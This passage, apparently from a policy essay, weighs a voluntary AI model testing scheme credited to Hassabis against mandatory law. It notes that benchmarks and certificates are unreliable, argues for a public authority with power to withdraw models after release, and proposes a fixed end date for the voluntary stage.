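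The best argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that the tests are unreliable. The council notes that benchmarks become too easy as models improve, that results often lack a stated margin of error, and that a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the system. If a law required models to pass such a test before sale, it might keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. This uncertainty is also a reason to give a public authority the power to withdraw a model after release, since a review in the 30 days before release could easily miss something.

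Hassabis's plan could become a substitute for law or part of it, depending on what happens when the voluntary stage ends. Congress could set an end date for that stage in advance and let the body ask for more time if its tests were not ready. Without a date, the companies that fund the body would have a say in when its tests were good enough to become mandatory.
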